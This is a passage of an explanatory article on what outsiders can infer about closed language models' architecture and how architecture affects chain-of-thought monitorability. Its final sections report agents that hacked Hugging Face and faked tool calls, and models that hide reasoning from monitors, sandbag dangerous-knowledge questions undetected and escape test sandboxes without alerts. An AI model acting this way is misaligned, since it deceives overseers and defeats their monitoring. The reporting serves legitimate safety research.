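Finlayson and colleagues tested the signature on outputs from four open-weight models, including gpt-oss. The model that produced an output always matched it best, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from the version saved just before it.

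Faking an output requires working out the shape of the ellipsoid, which takes d(d + 3)/2 outputs from a model of width d. The toy model would take 5, and a model with a width of 4,096 would take about 8.4 million. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting these outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. For a model with a width of 8,192 at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, it would have cost more than $16 million. Fitting the ellipsoid to that model's outputs with the paper's method would take thousands of years, according to a rough extrapolation from models no wider than 256. Finlayson and colleagues caution that someone might find a faster method.

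They propose that companies share the ellipsoid with a trusted third party, who could check whether a particular model produced a disputed answer. A product may pass some requests to a different network, as Anthropic's apps do when Claude Fable 5's safeguards detect certain high-risk subjects. This is a problem for any outside test of a closed model, and the check would help with it. But a signature identifies a particular set of final-layer weights, not the kind of network below them, and the check still requires the probabilities.

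### What the interfaces return now

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software. Its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists the settings for log-probabilities and logit bias as "Ignored", so users who request the probabilities won't get them.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. Users later reported in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, that the feature had worked on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro and then stopped. J_Kvt asked on the same forum whether this was a fault, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the change was intentional and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4, though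 Google would have to reverse its policy to bring log-probabilities back.

It is less clear which OpenAI models return log-probabilities. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported getting some from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. One also quoted the error message that OpenAI's interface gives for other GPT-5 models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". According to OpenAI's *model guidance*, users can't switch off GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. EvoLink, which sells access to AI models, reports on its blog that Astra rejects requests for log-probabilities. A vendor's blog is weak evidence, but the report is consistent with the error message.

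xAI's interface has also offered less than OpenAI's did in 2024. A third-party copy of its specification from early 2026, on the software documentation site docs.rs, still includes log-probabilities but marks logit bias as unsupported.

The exact methods of 2024 therefore no longer work on the leading closed models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that more limited output can still give a rough estimate of a model's width. The average error was 23% across 32 open-weight models, none of them hybrids. For a model with a width of 7,168, an error of that size would give an estimate of about 5,500 or 8,800.

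Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2024 that probabilities also help competitors train copies of a model, so hiding the width may not have been companies' main reason for these changes. The restrictions are therefore not evidence that a model has a new design.

### What the width cannot show

Neither of the 2024 studies relies on the network being a transformer. Carlini and colleagues write the model as

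softmax(W · g(p))

where p is the prompt and g is whatever computation produces the hidden vector. The rank depends on the size of that vector and on W, but not on how g works. Finlayson and colleagues call the network a transformer in their proof, then add in a footnote that any neural network would do.

Open-weight models show how little the width reveals about the rest of a design:

| Model | Width | Total parameters | Design |
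|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 65 billion | Full attention in every layer |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 8,192 | 2.4 trillion | Hybrid with a mixture of experts |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 7,168 | 1.6 trillion | Compressed attention and four residual streams |
| Kimi K3 | 7,168 | 2.8 trillion | Hybrid whose layers choose among earlier outputs |

The method would give the same number for Qwen3.8-Max and LLaMA 65B, although Qwen3.8-Max has about 37 times as many parameters. It would also not distinguish DeepSeek V4-Pro from Kimi K3, which differ in both their attention layers and their residual paths.

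Parallel streams are undetectable for a similar reason. DeepSeek V4-Pro combines its four streams into one vector before the final projection, so its outputs would reveal only that vector's width. Loops are also undetectable. Huginn uses the same final projection however many times it loops, so its measured width would not change.

In some designs, even the width can't be measured. Finlayson and colleagues point to models that read and write single bytes instead of tokens. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the rank can't go much above 256 however wide the network is. A company could also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues made the smallest GPT-2 appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding false dimensions to its final layer, with almost no effect on its predictions. A measurement that the developer hasn't confirmed is therefore less certain than the mathematics suggests.

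More complete measurements of the outputs have the same limitation. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) examines the logits across many continuations of many texts, instead of only the next token after each prompt. The rank of this larger table of logits reflects how the model carries information forward, but the rank alone can't show whether attention produced the logits. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) describes a theorem showing that if the table has a rank of at most d, a simple recurrent model with a hidden state of d numbers can produce the same logits.

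If OpenAI published Astra's full probabilities, outsiders could probably measure the width of its residual stream within days, but the width alone wouldn't show whether the model loops. The looped models in the SMELT study had narrower residual streams, so a stream that was unusually narrow for the amount of computation per token might hint at looping. However, an ordinary network with more layers could also have such a stream, and outsiders would first have to estimate the computation from the model's price and speed.

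## What do speed, price and behaviour reveal about a closed model?

The computation needed for each token affects how fast a model generates text and how much it costs to run, so outsiders can try to estimate the model's size from its speed and price. They can also test it with questions that models with some architectures should answer better than others.

### From memory bandwidth to speed

To write one token, a chip has to read from its memory the weights that the token uses and the KV cache of the text so far. This reading often takes longer than the arithmetic, so it limits the speed. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, close to the 95 billion of Qwen3.8-Max. At one byte each they take up 100 GB, and a recent Nvidia chip reads about 8 TB per second:

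100 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second = 12.5 milliseconds

The model can therefore take 80 steps a second, so each user gets at most 80 tokens a second. An outsider who measured the model's speed could calculate the 100 GB from it, but only by making assumptions about how the company runs the model.

| Setup | Each chip reads per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip, one byte per parameter | 100 GB | 12.5 ms | 80 |
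| The same, with a 25 GB KV cache | 125 GB | 15.6 ms | 64 |
| Half a byte per parameter | 50 GB | 6.25 ms | 160 |
| Two chips, each with half the weights | 50 GB | 6.25 ms | 160 |
| One chip, speculative decoding | 100 GB | 12.5 ms | 240 |

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one step. The last row assumes that each step yields three tokens on average and ignores the time the small model takes.

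Adding chips helps less than the table suggests, because the chips have to exchange results as they work. The research group Epoch AI modelled this communication in 2025 and found that network delays are a critical bottleneck. It also found that the achievable speed of a transformer without experts falls roughly with the square root of its parameter count. A model four times as large would therefore run at about half the speed, rather than the quarter that the simple calculation predicts.

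Companies also process tokens from many users together in a batch, so one reading of the weights serves them all. In a mixture of experts, different tokens can use different experts, so a batch usually needs more of the weights than a single token does. A token in Qwen3.8-Max uses 10 of the 512 routed experts in each block. If 100 tokens picked their experts at random, they would use about 86% of the experts, and the chips would have to read most of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters. With large batches, speed therefore depends more on total size than on active size.

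Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and used to work on Google's chips, explained how to choose the batch size in an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast. (The host, Dwarkesh Patel, is an investor in MatX.) If B is the number of users in the batch, each step takes at least as long as the slower of these:

Arithmetic: B × active parameters ÷ multiplications per second

Reading weights: total parameters ÷ parameters read per second

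On most recent chips, the first rate is about 300 times the second. The two times are therefore equal when B is 300 × total ÷ active parameters, or about 7,600 users for Qwen3.8-Max. With fewer users, the arithmetic units sit idle for part of each step.

Pope's rule of thumb for the length of a step is a bigger problem for inferring size from speed. Companies tend to fill a chip's memory with weights and caches and read all of it once per step. A step therefore lasts as long as that read, which takes about 15 milliseconds on Nvidia's Rubin chips and about 20 on many earlier ones. A company that follows this rule gets 50 to 70 steps a second whether its model is large or small, though a smaller model leaves room for more users.

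The same weights can also run at different speeds. Patel mentions fast modes that stream tokens 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, and Pope attributes the difference mainly to smaller batches.

### From long-context prices to the KV cache

Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope used this to estimate how much cache the model reads. The arithmetic for each new token stays nearly constant as the text grows, but the time needed to read the cache rises in proportion to its length. At some length, reading takes over as the main cost. Pope assumed that Google had put its price step near that point, and that the batch was large enough to make the cost of reading weights negligible. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of study notes on the lecture, gives the resulting formula:

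Cache bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (300 × length of text)

A guessed 100 billion active parameters and 200,000 tokens give an estimate of about 1,670 bytes per token. Qwen3.8-Max needs about 94,000 bytes per token if it stores each number in two bytes, while DeepSeek V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token for its long-range cache.

Pope suggested two designs that could explain such a small number. The layers that attend to the whole text could share one cache. With eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at one byte per number, that cache would take 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 bytes per token. Or the model could use sparse attention, storing a larger cache but reading only part of it to generate each token. We can't tell from the price which design is right, because the formula estimates how much data the chips read, not how much they store. But either would mean that Gemini doesn't use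 full attention with a separate cache in every layer. That conclusion could hold even if the guess about active parameters is far off, provided the price step reflects Google's costs.

This proviso is doubtful. Willison noted in March 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its long-context premium for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a million-token prompt costs the same per token as a short one. Applied to this flat price, Pope's method would put the crossover beyond a million tokens and the cache below 333 bytes per token, again assuming 100 billion active parameters. That is well under half of what DeepSeek's heavily compressed design needs. More likely, Anthropic chose a simple price and accepted a lower margin on long prompts.

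The gap between input and output prices is another clue. A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel, reading the weights once for all of them, but it writes its answer one step at a time. Pope therefore takes an output price several times the input price as a sign that memory limits the writing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.8 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and Grok 4.5 at $2 and $6. Output is therefore five times the price of input for Claude and three times for Grok. That difference could reflect the models' architectures, but it could equally reflect different hardware or a newer competitor trying to win customers.

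### Timing long prompts

Delays are harder to set by policy than prices. In 2026, Epoch AI measured how long closed models take to produce their first token after receiving a prompt. The researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens in random order, asked for a one-word reply, and put a new number near the start of each prompt so that the company could not reuse earlier work on the rest. They fitted this curve to the results, where x is the length in millions of tokens:

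Delay in seconds = α + βx + γx²

Full attention contributes to γ, while linear attention and attention to nearby tokens contribute only to β.

| Model | β | γ | 95% interval for γ, from a second fitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.5 | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
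| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

Epoch AI detected a clear quadratic part in the OpenAI models but none in Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 probably relies much less on full attention than the OpenAI models do, perhaps because it uses linear, sparse or local attention layers. The measurements for Opus 5 were too noisy to show whether it has a quadratic part.

OpenAI seems to have cut back on full attention too. In an ordinary transformer, each token needs about 12 × width² multiplications for a block's weights and 2 × width for every earlier token it attends to. Since the average token in a prompt of n tokens has n/2 tokens before it, the two amounts are equal when n is 12 times the width. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, that would be about 147,000 tokens with full attention in every block. In the fitted curves, the quadratic part equals the linear part only at 1.1 million tokens for GPT-5.6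 Sol and 1.8 million for Astra. The comparison is rough, because experts change the balance and chips may handle the two kinds of arithmetic at different speeds, but the gap is large. A mixture of full and local attention, as in gpt-oss, would help explain it.

A company could also flatten its curve by giving longer prompts more chips. Epoch AI found that GPT-6.1 Sol has a γ 59% lower than GPT-6 Sol's, and that it is slower on short prompts but faster on the longest. OpenAI may have changed the attention layers or only how it serves the model.

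The curve can't show whether a model loops its blocks, because running every block twice doubles both the linear and the quadratic work, just as doubling the number of blocks would.

### Estimates of total size

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used speed and price to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. He started from 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and calculated how much smaller a model would have to be to run at GPT-4o's speed and price. He warned that the GPT-4o estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published either model's size. Two weeks later, a Microsoft paper on medical errors also gave 200 billion for GPT-4o, but it described most of its figures as estimates, so it doesn't confirm his.

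Erdil also gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would be larger than GPT-4. Musk later said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 have 3 trillion parameters, which fits that forecast.

A newer method estimates a model's size from its recall of obscure facts instead of its speed or price. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a minor museum opened or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its parameters. Across 93 open-weight models, a tenfold increase in total parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters, as one would expect if every expert stores facts. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, so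 the relationship between score and size doesn't seem to change as training methods improve.

| Model | Li's estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 trillion | 0.6 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

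The estimate for Grok 4 is two-thirds of Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters. It passes, but the test was easy because any figure from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion would have passed. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is almost certainly too low, because recent Opus models decline to answer far more often and Li scores a refusal the same as a wrong answer.

Small changes in the score have large effects on the estimate. DeepSeek V4-Pro gained 17.3 points when it could reason in writing before answering, enough to multiply its estimated size by twelve even though its weights were the same. Li also had only two open models above a trillion parameters to calibrate the top of the scale. Comparing the sizes of two models may be more realistic than estimating the size of one, and *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) treats comparison as a separate, easier problem.

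Size estimates based on a model's price and on its knowledge don't always match. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, in *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, found that among models of known size, larger ones tend to have higher input prices. Yet Anthropic cut its output price from $75 to $25 per million tokens between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, while Li's knowledge-based estimates for the two are nearly the same, at 847 and 892 billion parameters. Anthropic may have reduced the active parameters, moved to cheaper hardware or accepted a lower margin.

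### Copying and recall

Jelassi and colleagues proved that models with attention can copy texts too long for the fixed-size memory of a purely recurrent model. For a large model, though, this limit is very high. The linear-attention layers of Qwen3.8-Max hold about 145 million numbers, or 2.3 billion bits at two bytes each. A million tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 250,000 carry about 18 million bits, so in principle the memory could hold them more than a hundred times over. A perfect copy therefore wouldn't strictly prove that a model uses attention, but it would make a purely recurrent design very unlikely, because trained models use such memories far less efficiently. It would not distinguish full attention from a hybrid or from sparse attention.

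Failures on long texts reveal even less about a closed model's architecture. In *Context Rot* (2025), Kelly Hong and colleagues at the database company Chroma asked 18 models to copy a text made of one repeated word, with a single different word inserted. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, both for closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and for open Qwen3 models, which have full attention in every layer.

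### Tracking a changing state

In one puzzle, five cups each hide a different coin, someone swaps two cups at a time, and the model must say where each coin ends up without writing anything down. A classical recurrent network can update its hidden state after each swap, however many there are. William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, transformers and Mamba-style models with a fixed number of layers can't solve the puzzle for sequences of every length. In their experiments, both kinds of model needed more layers as the sequences grew, while a recurrent network needed only one.

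So the test separates classical recurrence from attention, but it groups Mamba with the transformer. A small change to a design can also move it to the other group. Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues found in 2024 that DeltaNet can learn to track whether a count is odd or even if β in its update rule can go up to 2 instead of 1, which lets an update reverse the sign of a stored value.

A large model's many layers make the limit hard to reach. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and repeat until one is left. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps. A frontier model that fails at 50 swaps probably hasn't learned this method, and its failure wouldn't show that it has too few layers.

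Well-known tests of closed models have also let them write out their work. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Accuracy collapsed as the puzzles grew. Because the models could record each position in text, the results provide little evidence about what the network can track internally.

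### Several steps without writing

Latent multi-hop reasoning means answering a question such as "Who is the mother of Ada's mother?" from memory, without writing out the steps. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) contrasts it with the open-book version, in which the model gets documents to search. Each lookup needs another block or loop, so the number of lookups a model can manage might indicate its depth.

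*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined the open models GPT-J and Llama 3 on two- to four-step questions they had answered correctly. At the last token of the question, the final answer often became readable in earlier layers than the intermediate answers. In Opus 4.5's arithmetic, by contrast, Anthropic found 21, 42 and 49 in that order. If models don't always take one step after another, we can't work out how many layers a model has by counting its steps.

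Closed models have improved quickly on these questions. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published a test in which models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

None did much better than chance on four steps. Gemini 3 Pro's lead could come from greater depth, better knowledge of the individual facts, or training on similar questions. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5, so scores don't always rise with each generation. Greenblatt also found that some recent models do better on mathematics problems when the prompt repeats the question or adds meaningless filler. The extra tokens give the model more parallel computation without adding layers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a deeper network.

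Outsiders can't run this test properly on GPT-6 Astra, the model for which it would be most useful, because OpenAI doesn't let users switch off its reasoning.

### How far the evidence goes

Another weakness of all the behavioural tests is that training can imitate an architectural effect. A developer can raise a model's scores by training it on millions of swap puzzles or two-step questions, without changing its architecture. This problem also affects the GraphWalks argument that Claude Mythos loops. Tests through an app are less reliable than tests through the programming interface, because apps can search the web or run code in the background.

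A single product name may cover several networks. Li's work offers a partial check on this, because models that share weights tend to give the same wrong answers about obscure facts. By this measure, each GPT-5 point release looked like a retrained model rather than a light revision of the previous one.

The table assumes careful testing through the programming interface, with no tools and, for the last two rows, no written reasoning.

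| Evidence | Total size | Active size | Depth | Attention type | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing speed | Weak | Weak | No | No | No |
| Prices | Weak | Weak | No | Weak | No |
| Delay on long prompts | No | Weak | No | Moderate | No |
| Obscure facts | Within about 3× | No | No | No | No |
| Copying and recall | No | No | No | Can make pure recurrence unlikely | No |
| State tracking | No | No | Weak | Weak | Weak |
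| Multi-step questions | No | No | Weak | No | Weak |

Comparing a model's recall of obscure facts with its speed and price could in principle reveal looping. Recall indicates how many parameters the model stores, while speed and price depend on how much it computes. A looped model computes more than its stored parameters would suggest. But running every block twice only doubles the computation, and the size estimate alone can be wrong by a factor of three. Models also vary in the share of their parameters that they use per token. Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that OpenAI's models are sparser than Anthropic's. An outsider could easily mistake a denser model for a looped one, because it would also do more computation than its stored knowledge suggests.

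## Does the architecture decide how much of a model's reasoning can be read?

An ordinary transformer has to write out any reasoning that takes more steps than it has layers, so people or other AI models can check part of its work by reading this chain of thought. According to Hashim, OpenAI said in 2025 that reading the chain of thought had helped it catch a model misbehaving during training. A joint paper that year by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called such monitoring a "unique" but "fragile" opportunity. An architecture that let models write out less of their reasoning would make the monitoring less effective.

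### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. The three work at Google DeepMind. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read. To find it:

1. Draw the whole computation as a circuit, including every run of the network and the connections between runs.
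2. Mark the points that people can read, such as written tokens.
3. Find the longest path between one readable point and the next.

Depth here means the number of successive operations, each on at most two numbers, rather than the number of layers, because it is unclear what counts as a layer in an unusual design. Adding eight numbers takes three steps: four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, so a wider network is only slightly deeper. Strictly, a network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit for a large network, but any such circuit, shallowest or not, gives an upper bound on the depth.

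For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, with T tokens of text, the bounds are:

| Parameters | Bound | At the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| 4 billion | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| 12 billion | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| 27 billion | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's opaque depth. A longer chain of thought therefore hardly changes the opaque depth, although it greatly increases the total amount of reasoning.

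The next table shows how the depth grows in other designs. L is the number of layers, D is the width, and C is the number of reasoning steps. O(…) means the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L (log T + log D)) |
| Classical recurrent layers | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous latent reasoning | O(L C (log T + log D)) |
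| Stored memories that people can't read | No limit in these terms |

In continuous latent reasoning, a model passes hidden states from one step to the next instead of text. If Gemma 3's largest model took 1,000 such steps and people couldn't read the hidden states, the bound would rise from 11,662 to nearly 12 million.

### Reading a diffusion model

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, Google's open-weight diffusion model, revises a passage over up to 48 rounds. Each round passes the next a draft in ordinary tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of likely tokens.

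In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth with and without assuming that people can read these intermediate states.

| Model | Bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Gemma 4 model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, intermediate states readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

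The middle figure assumes all 48 rounds. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut it to about a third.

The team tested which assumption fits by removing information from the vectors. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, did not lower the model's scores on programming, mathematics and science tests. The remaining tokens were usually guesses at the final text at or near that position, though the eight-token version kept many that made no sense. DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4.

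The lower figure is therefore partly specific to one trained model. Engels and colleagues point out that DiffusionGemma's design pulls the vectors towards the embeddings of real words, and that a different design or heavy reinforcement learning could make them much harder to read. Readable drafts also don't fully show how the model reached its answer, because every position can change in every round.

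These figures also cast doubt on a side result in the earlier paper, where Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that a mixture of experts probably lowers opaque depth. They based this on their automatic calculator, which gave 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But the mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, and they tested it on much shorter texts. With the same calculator, Engels and colleagues got 21,235 for the Gemma 4 model with experts and 13,750 for the larger one without them.

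### A number that developers could report

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, wanted a measure that a developer could calculate before training a model. The team, at the safety organisation Redwood Research, calls its version NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. It replaces the judgement about what people can read with rules about where an output came from. A model's output breaks the chain if:

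- the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images;
- the developer has not added new symbols or vectors to what the model can output there;
- later steps still treat it as the same kind of data.

DiffusionGemma has a high NLS depth under these rules because it passes on vectors as well as text. Evidence that people can partly read those vectors doesn't change its depth. The Jacobian lens and similar tools offer another way to read a model, but Sheffield and colleagues doubt that they can fully replace a written chain of thought.

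For a standard transformer with L blocks, width d and a text of S tokens, they give this approximation, with the logarithms rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

A model with 100 blocks, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling its width adds just 400. Running all the blocks twice doubles the depth to 17,200, and running only the middle half twice raises it to 12,900. (These figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma, because the two teams allow different basic operations.)

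Looping is far worse by this measure if the passes share a KV cache, which Sheffield and colleagues note that Huginn's developers also proposed. The first pass at a new token could then read keys and values left by the last pass at an earlier token. Hidden results could therefore travel from the top of the network back to the bottom, so the depth grows with every token. This means two models with the same number of loops can differ enormously in how much they could compute without it being read.

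In open-weight models, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. None of those that write a chain of thought exceeds a depth of 17,000. Their developers have lengthened reasoning mainly by letting models write more. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have unusually high depth for their number of layers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning in K3, whose linear-attention layers carry a hidden memory from token to token. This memory adds only moderately to the depth, because a computer can calculate it largely in parallel. They attribute V4-Pro's figure to a flaw in the definition, since it comes from long chains of arithmetic that take very little compute. The 20 rounds of rescaling in its hyper-connections are probably an example.

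They want developers to track and publish NLS depth. A company that keeps its architecture secret could give its depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated the same way. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 was an informal version of this, but GPT-4's depth is also secret. If a model can run with different numbers of loops, the most important figure is the highest depth used in practice. They add that the highest depth at which the model still works well could also be informative, since it would show how many loops the company could usefully run.

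By design, NLS depth does not reflect most of what happens after pre-training. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, its NLS depth would stay the same. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose NLS depth as a complement to direct tests of monitoring.

### Would a little looping matter?

When The Information reported that Astra loops its layers, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". In comments quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he accepted that the amount of looping seemed limited and that Astra would still depend on written reasoning. He most feared that OpenAI would keep scaling up the looping until the model reasoned almost entirely in hidden states.

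Greenblatt had just helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. The agents faked some of their tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software. Greenblatt argued that agents able to plan at length in hidden states could have used faked tool calls to build an elaborate false record.

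Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research likewise warned that OpenAI could massively increase the recurrence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Astra is hard to monitor*, thinks low depth won't last if greater depth works better, because every company will be tempted to add more. Hashim reports that some people regard any such step, however small, as "crossing the Rubicon" because it breaks a norm against trading readable reasoning for performance.

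The reply is that running a model's layers in a loop a modest number of times is equivalent to adding layers. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody objected when OpenAI went from 48 layers in the largest GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3. If a harmful plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a model with a total depth of 100 has to write down parts of the plan whether or not it loops, while an ordinary 1,000-layer model wouldn't have to.

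Some critics accepted much of this. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but after Pachocki's statement he described the increase in depth as minor. He still urged companies to go no further. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI agreed about the larger danger. He wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent model would be among the darkest of the current AI era, but said that day had not come.

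The reply is correct about depth, and Redwood's formula treats the two designs alike, but the reply is less convincing about what might happen next. Every ordinary layer needs its own parameters, and even large increases in model size have added little depth. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling the depth by looping would equal years of ordinary growth. More loops need no new parameters, which removes one limit on depth. But each pass still takes computation, and most published designs use two to four passes. A rapid increase in depth would therefore require someone to find a way to make many loops worthwhile.

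### How readable is Astra?

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

OpenAI measured this for Astra by having GPT-5.6 Sol answer questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers added a hint to a problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol had to detect whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer.

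| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Harder to monitor at most lengths |
| Actions and final answers | Easier to monitor |
| Both | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

Most of the gap in the first row arose because Astra writes shorter chains of reasoning, and sometimes none. Much of the gap disappeared when the two models wrote chains of similar length, especially long ones. It remained in two tests, where Astra gave reasons that looked independent of the researchers' change even though that change was influencing its answer.

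OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade a monitor. In one test, researchers told it to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the researchers mentioned that such a monitor was watching, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all. In another test, researchers told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. The chain-of-thought monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

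Astra could not hide long reasoning inside innocent text. When OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems that it could solve only by writing out its work, a monitor that saw everything always detected the attempt. OpenAI concluded that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need no chain of thought. Mowshowitz objects that a model could still use its notes for the harmless parts of a harmful task, as a revolutionary could write train times in a notebook that the secret police will read.

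Two underlying abilities have changed sharply. The first is models' control over their chain of thought, which is tested by telling them, for example, to avoid certain words or alternate upper and lower case. In a study from early 2026, 13 models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI measured compliance rates of 1.7% for GPT-5.5, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. When told to think about something other than the question, Astra described sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly.

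The second is reasoning without writing it out. AISI estimated the difficulty at which a model solves half of a set of competition mathematics problems with no chain of thought, measured by the time a person would need. The estimates were 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, though AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that in December AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes and the best earlier model at about 6.

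The December work covers other companies' models too. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

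AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. Because the monitor saw only actions, this result reflects how well the model disguises them and is not evidence about the model's depth.

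### Architecture or training?

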